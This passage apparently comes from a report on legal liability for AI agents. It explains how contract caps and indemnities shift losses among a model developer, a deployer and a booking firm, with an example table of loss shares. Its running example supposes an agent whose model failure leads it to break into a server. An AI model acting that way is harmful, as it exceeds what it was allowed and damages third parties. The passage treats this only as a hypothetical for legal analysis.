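Each limit makes liability more predictable by requiring some victims to prove fault. A cap is easier to justify than a limit to high-risk uses, because an agent doing a harmless task can still cause serious damage. The group also discussed keeping fault-based liability but easing the burden of proof with presumptions, which would still give careful companies a defence.

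### What contracts can change

Companies can agree on a different division among themselves. A disclaimer states that a supplier does not accept responsibility for certain losses, and a cap limits how much the supplier can owe its customer. An indemnity is one company's promise to cover another's liability.

Suppose that Z recovers its full €100,000 under joint and several liability, and that the Shapley shares apply unless a contract changes them. The contract terms in the table are invented too.

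| Contract between the developer and Y | Developer's loss | Y's loss | Booking firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | €40,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| Developer owes Y at most €10,000, and Z collects from Y | €10,000 | €70,000 | €20,000 |
| Y indemnifies the developer | €0 | €80,000 | €20,000 |
| Y indemnifies the developer but is insolvent | €80,000 | €0 | €20,000 |

Z's compensation is the same in every row because Z never agreed to the contract. The cap protects the developer only against claims by Y. If Z collected from the developer instead, the developer could recover €40,000 from Y and €20,000 from the booking firm, and would bear its ordinary share, €40,000. An indemnity protects the developer whichever company Z collects from, but only while Y can pay.

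The scope of an indemnity matters as much as its amount. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites a 2023 Microsoft commitment as an example of the indemnities that generative AI suppliers already offer. The commitment covered copyright claims against business customers who used Microsoft's AI assistants with the built-in safeguards switched on. If a customer's agent broke into a server, the customer could not use this commitment to recover what it paid the victim.

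Nguyen and colleagues would let developers and deployers divide the loss largely by contract, since both are usually companies that can negotiate before an accident or settle afterwards. This is realistic for two large companies. IMDA's working group was more worried about smaller ones, because a supplier with more money, market power and legal expertise can use its contract terms to push liability onto companies further down the chain, however the law first assigns it.

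Legislators can restrict such terms. In the discrimination cases that Colorado's new law covers, a contract cannot make a developer or deployer pay for liability that results from the other's acts or omissions. An exception applies if the developer met its documentation duties and the deployer used the technology in a way the developer had not intended, documented or contracted for. Businesses can still agree on other terms and insure themselves. If a similar rule applied to the break-in, the developer could not pass the cost of its model's failure to Y by contract, so it would still have a reason to correct the model.
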